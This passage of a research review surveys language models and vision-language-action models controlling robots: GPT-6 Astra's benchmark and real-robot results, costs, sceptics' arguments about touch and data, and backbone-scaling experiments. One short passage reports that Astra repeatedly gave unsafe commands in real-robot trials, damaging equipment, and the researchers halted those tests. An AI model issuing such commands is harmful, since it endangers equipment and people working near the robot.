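It's hard to tell whether Astra fails at delicate work because it lacks physical understanding or because it lacks information. When Zhou and colleagues gave it more information on four LIBERO-Plus tasks, its success rate rose from 47.5 per cent with ordinary images to 60 per cent when it also received the position and optics of the cameras, and to 67.5 per cent with a full map of distances.

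Touch sensing made a larger difference. On five tasks that involve contact, such as plugging in an HDMI cable, Astra succeeded 14 per cent of the time from camera images alone. Adding pictures from touch sensors raised this to 30 per cent, and giving it the same forces as written numbers raised it to 50 per cent. When the numbers rose suddenly, the model could back off, change the angle and try again. This partly answers Generalist's objection that internet-trained models have no experience of touch, because a model can evidently use force readings given as text.

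Better sensing doesn't solve every problem. Zhou and colleagues built a set of tasks that are simple to understand but need careful turning and alignment, and Astra completed 11.1 per cent of them without demonstrations. Astra also failed to predict the effects of its own actions. When told to open a drawer and put a bowl in it, the robot opened the drawer, which then blocked its way to the bowl.

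Many-fingered hands are harder still. On 24 tasks with a simulated humanoid's hands, Astra succeeded 19 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for π0.5 and 60.5 per cent for the best trained policy. In one of the Galbot team's tests, the hand had to keep turning a cylinder between its fingers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning kept the cylinder at the right angle 77 per cent of the time, while Astra did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Astra usually kept hold of the cylinder but barely turned it, because turning it requires some fingers to let go while the others hold on.

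### Learning by repeated practice

A language model can also practise a task and keep notes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, call this physical recursive self-improvement, or physical RSI, though the name overstates the process because the model's weights never change. After each failed attempt, the model receives a score and a reason for the failure, then revises a folder of notes, code and tools that it can use next time.

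The researchers chose 18 RoboDojo tasks of varying difficulty and allowed up to 17 rounds of practice on each. The table shows how many tasks each model completed at least once.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 of 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11 of 18 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 18 |
| Gemini 4 | 6 of 10 |

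By October, Astra was no longer the only model that could do this sort of work, but the Claude models did it differently. In later rounds, over 96 per cent of their actions came from programs they had written, which is closer to the coding agents that plan and program than to using an LLM as the policy. Astra chose about 99 per cent of its actions itself.

Practice stopped at the first success, always with the same arrangement of objects, so the table doesn't show how reliably a model could repeat the task. With seventeen tries, a model could also succeed by luck. To check for luck, Li and colleagues ran Astra on six tasks with a new arrangement in every round. In rounds four to six, it succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts when it could use its earlier experience, and in 3 of 36 when it started afresh each time. When the team withheld only the grader's feedback, it succeeded in 5. Much of the learning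 therefore depended on the simulator's exact reports of what had gone wrong, which a robot wouldn't get in an ordinary kitchen.

The model's notes were somewhat useful in new situations. With its folder frozen after six rounds, Astra succeeded in 25 of 60 attempts on arrangements it had not practised. In three cases, a Claude model that started with notes from other tasks solved a task several rounds earlier than it had without them.

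### Humanoids and the speed of thought

A language model's performance with a humanoid depends heavily on what keeps the robot upright. In the Galbot team's simulated tests, pretrained controllers handled balance while Astra chose speeds, directions and targets for the body. With this help, Astra beat the published results of three reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks. On six tasks from another benchmark, such as passing a carton from one hand to the other, it succeeded in 50 of 60 trials, using written instructions it had revised after earlier attempts.

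The team also asked Astra to work out the walking movements in detail. For each half-second of motion it had to write 1,625 numbers, covering the height, speed and lean of the body and the position and speed of 29 joints. A trained controller then tried to follow them through an obstacle course. None of five attempts reached the goal. In the last and best, the robot stayed on its feet for 30 seconds, got 2.6 metres closer and stopped 6.5 metres short. Those 30 seconds needed 250 calls to the model, at an average of 39.86 seconds each:

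250 × 39.86 s ≈ 9,965 s ≈ 2.8 hours

The simulator paused during every call. A planner designed for this robot took about 0.08 seconds per plan and reached the goal in 13 seconds.

Balance needs even faster decisions. Berman and colleagues give a rate of 83 a second for their legged robots, or one every 12 milliseconds. The models they tested made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, even without writing out reasoning first, so they would have to become 200 to 400 times faster.

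The obvious solution is to leave balance to a fast controller. On a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, Astra used the manufacturer's walking controller and completed all three trials of turning, approaching a target and stopping. If the controller is learned, this setup does not meet the strict definition of LLM as policy. It barely weakens Isola's argument, though, because most commercial four-legged robots already have such controllers available, and a model in the cloud can send them commands.

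An arm on a fixed base can stay still while the model works, but the rest of the kitchen keeps changing. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a simulated flat in which time keeps running while the model works. Astra correctly decided that the burner should go off once an egg had set, but the robot didn't turn it off until about 90 seconds later, by which time the egg had charred. In another run, the robot put the milk away and then carried fruit to the table, leaving the fridge open for almost eight minutes.

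### Trials on real robots

Zhang and colleagues had planned to run RoboDojo's real-world tests too, but they stopped after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands. Some of these commands damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt.

The 12-benchmark study got further, with eight robots ranging from single arms to the Unitree humanoid. Astra had no demonstrations to learn from. Each trial normally lasted up to an hour, and an operator held an emergency stop throughout.

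| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching on wheels | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

The breadth of these trials supports Isola. One model operated every robot without training for any of them, and it sometimes worked out its own solution to a problem. When it was asked to put a flower in a vase with a two-armed robot, the mouth of the vase wasn't visible from the arm holding the stem. The model moved the free arm until the camera on that arm's wrist had a clear view, then put the flower in. A policy trained on demonstrations would be unlikely to do this, because a person steering a robot can usually see the vase directly and has no need to move the camera.

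To connect a new robot, people still had to write down the joint limits, the camera positions and the safety rules, and sometimes advice on the task. With one pair of many-fingered hands, Astra failed to grasp an object in all three attempts, then succeeded in three out of three after someone supplied ready-made grasping movements.

Real robots also cannot make the long series of retries that produced the 81.9 per cent in simulation. A collision can trip a protective stop that the model has no way to clear, and dropped objects stay where they fall. Repeated grasping heated one robot's finger to 62 °C, and both of another robot's attempts to collect flowers ended when its torso overheated. On the Unitree humanoid, one attempt to pick something up and drop it elsewhere took over an hour, about 90 per cent of which was spent waiting for the model.

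Zhou and colleagues found a similar split in their own real-world tests. Astra was reliable at basic picking and placing, but its overall success rate was 40 per cent, and it failed some tasks every time. With repeated corrections, an attempt could last about 20 minutes.

In Berman and colleagues' real-world runs with a four-legged robot and earlier models, most of the mistakes were spatial. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly placed a small trash can safely to one side, and the robot walked into it and dragged it along with its leg. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it. No model completed a full lap of the office corridors.

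### What an attempt costs

The cost and time required for direct control vary widely with the task and the set-up. Jedlicki and colleagues paid 39 cents per RoboMME attempt. The average attempt took nine to ten model calls of 18.3 seconds each, or about three minutes.

RoboDojo is much more expensive. In the Galbot team's tests, Astra alone used 1.13 billion tokens over 50 attempts, or about 23 million each. Almost all of these were earlier parts of the conversation, which the provider stores and charges for at a lower rate. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* estimates that, with this discount, a million tokens cost about a dollar, so an attempt would cost roughly $23. Sharing control with π0.5 brought the total down to about 12 million tokens, although Astra still had to review movements it didn't make.

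Time is the bigger obstacle for most practical uses. Zhou and colleagues found that a RoboDojo attempt took 28 minutes on average, more than ten times as long as with the trained policies they used for comparison. On one of the long LIBERO tests, Astra succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time, but a single attempt took nearly an hour.

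## The view that scale alone will not be enough

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods with ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Language models became the best-known example. Sceptics in robotics mostly accept this history but doubt that scale alone will soon bring similar progress to robotics. They make separate arguments about touch, the amount of data and the consequences of mistakes, and answering one may not answer the others.

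### Dexterity and the sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and sold thousands of factory robots, thinks humanoid robots are learning from the wrong data. When he published *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025, Figure AI and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids on video of people at work, which shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

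Brooks points out that earlier successes of machine learning relied on engineering specific to each kind of data. Speech recognition software cuts a recording into short frames and separates the frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible. The networks that transformed image recognition detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, a design based on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already split into tokens. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

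This history is suggestive, but many newer vision models learn from data much of the structure that engineers once built in. Preparing the signal well may therefore give a model an early advantage without being necessary.

His evidence from human hands is more direct. A hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. But she still lights the match, despite having had no chance to practise with numb fingertips. A robot that never had touch can learn from the start to rely on its cameras.

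Robots without a sense of touch have already done more than some sceptics expected. In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 household challenges meant to require more than cameras and simple grippers. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed robots using a key, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan. The company had fine-tuned an existing model, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks.

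The robots had no force sensors. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" vision-only robots. A camera on the wrist shows how the rubber fingers bend or how far a knife squashes the bread, and the policy can infer the force from those images.

These results contradict the claim that such tasks need touch sensors, but with an average success rate of 52 per cent, they don't show human dexterity. Holson had also included peeling an orange by hand because it takes both strength and fingertip precision, and the robot's gripper couldn't do it without a tool.

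*SimpleTouch* (2026) added touch readings to a pretrained VLA and reached an average success rate of 77.5 per cent, compared with 45.2 per cent for the best rival that also lacked pretraining on touch. It also beat a policy with large-scale touch pretraining by 21 percentage points on each of two insertion tasks. Robots may therefore learn to use touch without the huge store of recordings that Brooks says is missing.

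A robot may not need touch sensors once training is over. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trained a "teacher" policy with touch, then trained a camera-only "student" to copy the teacher's movements and internal features. On four tasks, the student succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time, close to the teacher's 79.5 per cent and well above the 61.5 per cent of an ordinary camera-only policy. This supports Brooks's view that training data should include touch, but not his view that the working robot must be able to feel.

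How much touch helps depends on the task. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), touch helped less when robots were placing objects. On three tasks with a lot of contact, robots with touch and no wrist camera did better than robots with a wrist camera and no touch, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. The study used one robot, one type of sensor and one training run. The SimpleTouch robots' tasks, inserting tubes and wiping boards, are also much less demanding than lighting a match.

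Brooks also objects that policies react to what the robot senses, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Better sensors wouldn't remove this difference. Models such as π0.7 have narrowed it somewhat with step-by-step instructions and a short visual memory, but they still have no explicit way to learn how touch should change a plan.

### Redoing the 100,000-year estimate

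The argument about quantity comes from Goldberg's editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). Goldberg gives the result of his conversion from data to human time but not each step. A calculation for text alone comes out close to it:

1. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (2025).
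2. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word, which makes 12 trillion words.
3. At 300 words a minute, also Sawtell-Rickson's assumption, a person would need 40 billion minutes to read them.
4. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so reading day and night would take

15.6 trillion ÷ 1.3 ÷ 300 ÷ 526,000 ≈ 76,000 years

Reading for eight hours a day would take three times as long. Sawtell-Rickson's own estimate is only about 20,000 years, mainly because it assumes much less text, roughly 2.3 trillion tokens.

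Goldberg remarks that at current rates a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. This estimate also assumes that an hour of robot data is worth an hour of reading and that the world keeps collecting about one year of robot data per year.

Data collection has already sped up. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) describes a robot model trained on 20,536 hours (2.3 years) of real-robot data and another 8,252 hours from handheld grippers. Even if recordings of people's hands count as much as robot data, Generalist's 57 years of data would still have to grow about 1,300-fold to reach 76,000 years.

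A more general formula shows which assumptions matter. The number of calendar years needed is

*T* = *K* / (*r* × *w* × *s* × *N* × *f*)

where *K* is the number of tokens to match, *r* is the number of camera frames per second, and *w* is how many text tokens one frame is worth. There are *s* seconds in a year (31.6 million), *N* robots in the fleet, and each robot records for a fraction *f* of the time. The table uses Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, ten frames a second and an eight-hour working day.

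| Value of one frame | 1 robot | 1,000 robots | 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 tokens | 1.5 million years | 1,500 years | 15 years |
| 1 token | 148,000 years | 148 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 tokens | 1,480 years | 1.5 years | 5 days |

The size of the robot fleet depends largely on money, but nobody knows how much a model can learn from each frame. A vision-language model may use hundreds of tokens to represent one image, but consecutive images are nearly identical, and the thousandth recording of the same towel adds little new information.

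The gap between robot data and language data depends on how the data are counted. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* cites an estimate that the Open X-Embodiment collection has about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language model's training text. *Will Generative AI Transform Robotics?*, a *Nature Machine Intelligence* editorial, reports that Jeannette Bohg of Stanford put the gap at a factor of 27 million.

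The roboticist Chris Paxton did a similar calculation in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* and reached an optimistic conclusion. He aimed for 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the older Llama 2, and counted one useful token per frame at ten frames a second. At that rate, one robot would need to record continuously for about 6,300 years. He raised this to 70,000 years because no robot gathers useful data every second. A thousand robots would need 70 years. Paxton then assumed that simulation would cut the time by a factor of ten and human video by another factor of ten, bringing it to 0.7 years. He expects such a project to cost about a billion dollars.

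The last two factors reduce a lifetime to a few months. Paxton acknowledges that these factors may not multiply, because simulation and video could both miss the same thing, such as how a gripper and an object interact. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is also sceptical of substitutes for real robot data.

All these estimates assume that a robot needs about as much data as a language model. It might need less, because a VLA starts with a backbone that already recognises plates and stoves, or it might need more, as Goldberg expects. Researchers can test this by measuring how much robots improve with each additional hour of varied data. They would have to count completed tasks, because a policy's prediction error can fall without the robot working any better, as the roboticist Jianlan Luo points out.

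### Getting robots to earn their data

Goldberg proposes selling robots that work but are not yet general-purpose, and letting them collect data on the job. He would build them partly with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules based on geometry and physics.

In the plate example, a learned model might find the plate and choose where to grip it. Conventional software would then calculate the joint angles, plan a path around the glass and correct the motors if the arm drifted. If the robot missed the plate, an engineer could test each module and repair the faulty one. Engineers usually fix a single large network by training it again with more data.

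Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, works this way. Over four years, its machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of robot data, far more than the largest teleoperated dataset he knew of. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help. Ambi used the data to improve sorting and to teach its robots to stack packages, which is quite a different skill. Goldberg says Waymo's robot taxis improve in a similar way.

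The economic argument is strong. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg notes that eight hours of teleoperation produce eight hours of data, and someone has to pay the operator. A sorting robot, by contrast, collects data while doing work that customers pay for.

But at Ambi's average of 5.5 robot-years per year, this plan would take about 18,000 years to reach 100,000 robot-years. The fleet would have to grow enormously. It would also have to keep moving into new kinds of work, because a robot can't learn much about kitchen work by handling parcels.

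In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton argues that cheaper data collection set off the recent progress. He singles out ALOHA, a low-cost set of arms for teleoperation, and UMI, a handheld gripper that records a person's movements without a robot. A complete mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. With these tools, people could record varied tasks outside the laboratory.

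Paxton used to favour planning and separate modules himself. He still expects robots to have modules, but thinks training will shape them and the available data will determine how engineers divide the system. He also concedes that demonstrations will run out and that robots will have to improve by practising. Like Goldberg, he thinks data will solve robotics "eventually", and the two differ mainly over how to get enough of it.

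The evidence from 2026 so far supports Paxton on the quantity of data, since the largest collections, from Generalist and NVIDIA, came from handheld devices and video of people rather than from robots at work. However, Goldberg's claim is also about reaching the reliability that customers will pay for, which large collections of recordings can't settle. A fair test would give two teams the same job and budget, let only one use engineered modules, and compare how soon each satisfied a customer.

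Engineering also remains part of systems that seem to do without it. In RoboDojo, for example, conventional software moved the arms for GPT-6 Astra.

### The debate in Atlanta

In May 2025, six roboticists debated the motion that "data will solve robotics and automation" at a major robotics conference in Atlanta, with Goldberg as moderator. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech spoke for the motion. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University spoke against it. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*.

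The even split in the debate doesn't measure opinion, because the speakers defended assigned, deliberately extreme positions before moving towards their own views, as the roboticist Reinhard Grassmann explains in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*.

Rus argued that physics models controlled settings well, but that nobody can write equations for folding laundry in someone's home. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that as his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers previously had to program.

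Billard replied that students need good examples rather than more of them, and that new data helps only if it contains new information. Kaelbling described intelligence as a combination of prior knowledge and data, so the question is how much of each to use. Park objected to the cost of collecting so much data. He added that if engineers build in all the physics a robot needs, the result is no longer a foundation model.

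Kaelbling's question is the most useful one because experiments can answer it. If built-in knowledge helps, a robot with it should need less data or practice. In VoxPoser (2023), for example, planned paths greatly shortened the practice a robot needed to open a door.

The speakers' own views were much closer. Rus and Tedrake also said that models supply the structure needed to interpret experience and apply it elsewhere, and Garg recommended a hybrid. Tedrake concluded that robotics will probably need both, and that it is unsettled "which takes the lead, and when".

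### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Even a robot with touch and plenty of data would make some mistakes that cannot be undone, a problem that chatbots mostly avoided. Language products could spread while they still made frequent mistakes because users caught many of them, and could delete a bad paragraph and ask again. A robot that handled 100 glasses a day with a 99 per cent success rate would break one a day on average.

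At an earlier conference debate, Chad Jenkins of the University of Michigan argued that robots will always need models based on physical understanding, because people must be able to rely on them. *Will Generative AI Transform Robotics?* adds that succeeding half or even three-quarters of the time on an unfamiliar task is impressive in a laboratory but unacceptable outside it.

Mistakes also make robot learning expensive. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) warns that learning by trial and error on real machines would destroy too many robots, and that flying robots could endanger people. A chatbot company can release an imperfect product and learn from users' corrections, but a robot maker has to be more careful about where its product fails.

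This argument is strongest for tasks that involve stoves, stairs or working near people. It is much weaker for laundry, where the robot can pick up a dropped towel, and for package handling, where Ambi's customers evidently tolerate a few dropped packages. Companies can start with jobs in which mistakes do little harm, as Goldberg advises. The robot's body matters too, and Holson prefers arms on a wheeled base because a humanoid that loses power falls over.

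Robots with engineered control have given some impressive demonstrations of safety. During the Atlanta debate, Goldberg recalled a lightweight robot that used no learning and shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a sharp razor. He jokingly challenged the other side to repeat it with a learned policy the following year. The shave shows that models of force and motion can make a robot gentle, but it was a single, carefully specified task.

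### Predictions with dates

Some sceptics have dated their predictions. Brooks, who reviews his predictions every January, expects the dexterity of deployed humanoids to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036. In 2025, Goldberg said that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive within ten years.

The evidence from 2026 supports Brooks more strongly for robots with fingered hands than for robots with simple grippers. GPT-6 Astra did badly with a humanoid's hands in simulation, and even the best trained policy often failed. Progress with simple grippers has been much faster. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, but he warns that each step towards working in new surroundings seems to take about ten times more data.

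It is easier to judge whether a robot has completed one of Holson's challenges than whether a word like "pathetic" is fair. After robots had completed nearly all of the first set, he published a harder one in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*. One task is to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, which requires speed and a gentle grip.

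## Does pretraining on text and images improve robot movement?

Most comparisons of the five views test whole systems that differ in training data, action heads and robots. To find out what pretraining on text and images contributes to movement, researchers have to keep these the same and change only the backbone. Several teams did this in 2026.

The crudest test removes pretraining altogether. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, trained the same network twice on the same robot demonstrations. One copy started from the weights of Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the other from random weights. They tested both copies on LIBERO's long tasks, a humanoid version of RoboCasa, and SimplerEnv, which takes policies trained on recordings of a real arm and tests them in a simulated copy of the arm's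 surroundings. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for models with a small action head.

| Test | Pretrained | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, long tasks | 92.4 | 66.6 |
| SimplerEnv | 45.8 | 19.4 |
| RoboCasa with a humanoid | 49.5 | 20.3 |

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on CALVIN, a simulated tabletop where the robot tries to carry out five instructions in a row. With an older Qwen model as its backbone, the robot completed an average of 3.9 instructions when the model was pretrained and 1.4 when its weights started out random.

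As in the RT-2 experiments, these gaps probably overstate the value of pretraining, because the network is too large to train from scratch on so few demonstrations. With a larger action head, Lin, Huang and colleagues found gaps of 22 to 23 points instead of 26 to 29. The gap was still large, and it appeared in every test. Pretraining on text and images evidently helps a robot, but it's less clear how, or whether more of it helps more.

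### A backbone with 552 billion parameters

The backbones of most VLAs are far smaller than the models behind the best chatbots. In November 2026, researchers from Galbot and three Chinese universities tried a much larger one. *ScaleVLA* uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open Chinese model with 552 billion parameters. The software runs the camera images and the instruction through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers and generates no text. The 20th layer outputs a list of 5,120 numbers for each piece of image or text, and the action head turns these lists into an action chunk by flow matching.

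Training on robot data changes only the action head, which starts from random weights, while the backbone stays frozen. Driess and colleagues had a success rate of zero with nearly the same arrangement, yet even the models with the smallest frozen backbones in the *ScaleVLA* experiments succeeded in about 91 per cent of LIBERO trials. The two studies used different tasks and different action heads. *ScaleVLA*'s head has 32 layers, plus four more that process the backbone's features first, and it may be able to recover details that a simpler head would miss.

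The team ran the same experiment with five smaller backbones from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2. The head, its starting weights and the demonstrations were the same each time. The table gives average success rates in per cent. The DexJoCo column covers five two-handed tasks with varied object positions.

| Backbone | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa, 30 demonstrations per task | RoboCasa, 100 per task | DexJoCo |
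|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2 | 29.3 | 22.4 | 45.2 | 31.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7 | 23.3 | 23.2 | 42.8 | 37.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7 | 31.3 | 25.6 | 45.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 43.3 | 38.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 94.0 | 30.1 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, 552 billion | 96.1 | 45.1 | 30.7 | 54.9 | 42.1 |

The largest backbone, a DeepSeek model, did best on every benchmark. It was also fast for its size, because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. It took 216 milliseconds to produce an action chunk on RoboCasa, compared with 115 for a 2-billion-parameter backbone, but it needed four data-centre processors instead of one.

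The most striking claim is that the large backbone needs little robot data. On LIBERO's goal tasks, it succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time after ten demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter backbone reached 85.6 per cent after fifty. If that held generally, a laboratory could cut teleoperation by four-fifths by using a bigger model.

Part of this advantage comes from the short training time. Every policy in that comparison received 5,000 training steps, which was enough for the large backbone but not for the small one. When the team trained both for longer, with five demonstrations per task, the small backbone rose on the goal tasks from 39.4 per cent at 5,000 steps to 69.6 at 40,000, while the large one stayed at about 77. Longer training therefore closed most of the 38-point gap. A larger gap remained on the long tasks, where the large backbone led by 71.8 per cent to 50.6 after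 20,000 steps. A large backbone does seem to need fewer demonstrations, but "a fifth as many" overstates the saving. The team didn't try the longer training with fifty demonstrations.

With all fifty, the largest backbone's advantage over the middle-sized ones nearly disappeared. It scored 95.4 per cent on the goal tasks, against 95.2 for the 32-billion-parameter Cosmos-Reason2, and the 8-billion-parameter one scored slightly higher than the largest on the long tasks.

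### Whether size is the reason

Increasing the backbone from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters raises scores by two or three points on LIBERO but hardly changes them on RoboCasa, where they should also rise if size were what mattered. Each RoboCasa score comes from 1,200 trials, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the differences among the smaller backbones could easily be chance. The nine-point jump to DeepSeek's model, with 100 demonstrations per task, is too large to attribute to chance.

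The larger Qwen3-VL model did worse than the smaller one on LIBERO-PRO. Most of the gap came from tasks where the surroundings had been changed. The larger model succeeded about half as often on these, with 11.6 per cent against 24.2 on the goal tasks and 12.6 against 25.2 on the object tasks.

DeepSeek's model clearly had some advantage, but its size is only one possible explanation. It also comes from a different family, is about a year newer, and was trained on different data. In RoboCasa, it received 568 tokens per observation while the others received 212, so its input may have been more detailed. *VLM4VLA* gives some reason to doubt that extra detail explains the result. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues raised the image resolution from 224 to 768 pixels a side, performance on CALVIN barely changed, and it fell slightly when they froze the part of the model that processes images. But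 they used other models, and only a test of a small DeepSeek model with the same number of tokens could settle whether size explains the result.

The team also trained each policy only once, and a second run can give a different result. *ScaleVLA* lists two scores, 90.2 and 86.8 per cent, for the largest backbone on LIBERO's long tasks with the full set of demonstrations. The lead on LIBERO-PRO is much larger than that difference, so it is the best evidence that the large backbone generalises better. That lead covers only three of the benchmark's tests, though, and all three change the objects or the surroundings. They show that the policy copes better when things look different, but they don't show whether it understands instructions better.

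### Plugging in a charger

*ScaleVLA* also tests a real two-armed robot. The right arm picks up a phone charger and passes it to the left arm, which has to line up the plug with a power strip, push it in and let go. The team compared three backbones with the same new action head and the same 303 recordings. One was the backbone of π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had already trained on a large amount of robot data.

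| Backbone | Usual positions | Changed positions | Median time to insert the plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 86 seconds |
| π0.5's | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 81 seconds |
| DeepSeek, 552 billion | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 58 seconds |

Nine successes against four looks decisive, but ten trials is a small sample. Suppose the two backbones were equally good and the 13 successes fell at random among the 20 trials. Fisher's exact test gives the chance that at least nine of them would go to the larger backbone:

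[C(10,9) × C(10,4) + C(10,10) × C(10,3)] / C(20,13) = 2,220 / 77,520 ≈ 0.029

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally large gap in the other direction, gives about 0.06. With the changed positions included, the score is 17 of 25 against 9 of 25, and the figure drops to about 0.05. The large backbone is probably better at this task, but a repeat could well find a smaller gap.

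π0.5, whose backbone has about 3 billion parameters, succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts, while a model more than a hundred times its size succeeded in 17. For plugging in chargers, a small backbone trained on robot data could apparently provide most of the benefit. The larger model was faster at the insertion itself, which more than made up for its slower computation.

The two policies that differed most on the robot were almost identical on the usual measure of training, the average error in predicted actions on recordings the team had set aside. The error was 0.0095 for the small backbone and 0.0094 for the large one. Either this error doesn't reflect what determines whether an insertion succeeds, or luck affected the trials more than the success counts suggest.

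### Whether better chatbots make better backbones

*ScaleVLA* has only one very large model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues turned nine open vision-language models, from 1.7 billion to 31 billion parameters, into robot policies. To keep the comparison fair, they increased each model's parameter count by less than one per cent. A single extra token at the end of the input collects the model's information about the scene, and a small network converts that token's features into a movement. They then trained all the weights on robot data.

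The researchers compared each policy's results with the original model's scores on ordinary tests of vision and language, such as answering questions about charts and photographs. The correlation was 0.84 on CALVIN, where 1 would be a perfect match, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO's long tasks. Microsoft's Kosmos-2, the smallest model and one of the oldest, came last on CALVIN and first on SimplerEnv.

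*VLM4VLA* concludes that general ability is a poor guide to control. That may be right, but the experiment is weaker than it looks. Each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 trials and has a standard error of about 5 points, while the nine models' scores all lie between 45 and 60, so noise could hide a modest relationship between general ability and control. The relationship is strong on CALVIN, which used a larger sample of a thousand sequences per model. The general ability scores are also rough, because three of the nine models had results only on a few specialised tests, and the team scaled those scores down to make them comparable.

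The CALVIN results don't offer much evidence that larger models do better either. Their correlation comes mainly from the gap between the Qwen models and the other three. Among the four Qwen3-VL models, the one with 2 billion parameters did best, completing 4.14 instructions on average, and the one with 30 billion completed 4.08. This agrees with the flat stretch in *ScaleVLA*'s RoboCasa results. Over the range of model sizes that most laboratories can afford, a bigger backbone has so far done little to improve control.

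### Seeing or moving

A pretrained backbone could help a robot in at least two ways. It could help the robot recognise a plate and understand what "put it on the stove" means, or it could improve how the arm moves.

The backbone in *ScaleVLA* is frozen and was never trained to control a robot. Every command comes from the head, which learned from the same demonstrations in every case, so a better backbone can help only by giving the head a better description of the scene. That can matter a great deal for fine movement, since no head can line up a plug if the features don't represent its position precisely. In the charger trials, the three policies took about the same time to grasp the charger and hand it over, and all the failures in the usual positions happened during insertion.

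So the large backbone probably located the plug and socket more precisely. Its features might also contain information about what will happen next, such as how the plug will tilt when it touches the strip. Researchers could test this by giving both heads the exact positions of the plug and socket. If the small backbone then performed as well as the large one, the large one's advantage was in perception.

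*VLM4VLA* also points to vision as a bottleneck. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues froze the vision encoder, which turns images into features, performance fell sharply. A policy based on PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, dropped from 3.5 to 0.5 completed instructions on CALVIN. Freezing the word embeddings, the table that gives each token its initial list of numbers, made almost no difference. The researchers interpret this as evidence that language is less of a bottleneck, but the rest of the language model was still trained in every run, and robot instructions use few unusual words.

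A follow-up experiment tested whether the encoder only needed to adapt to simulated graphics. The team first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict a real robot's actions from real photographs, then built a policy from it with the encoder frozen and tested it on SimplerEnv. The policy succeeded 45.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent without the extra stage and 28.0 per cent when the encoder was also frozen during that stage. Since the extra stage included no simulated images, the encoder must have learned something else from it, presumably details such as the exact position of a plate's edge, which matter for moving an arm but not for answering questions.

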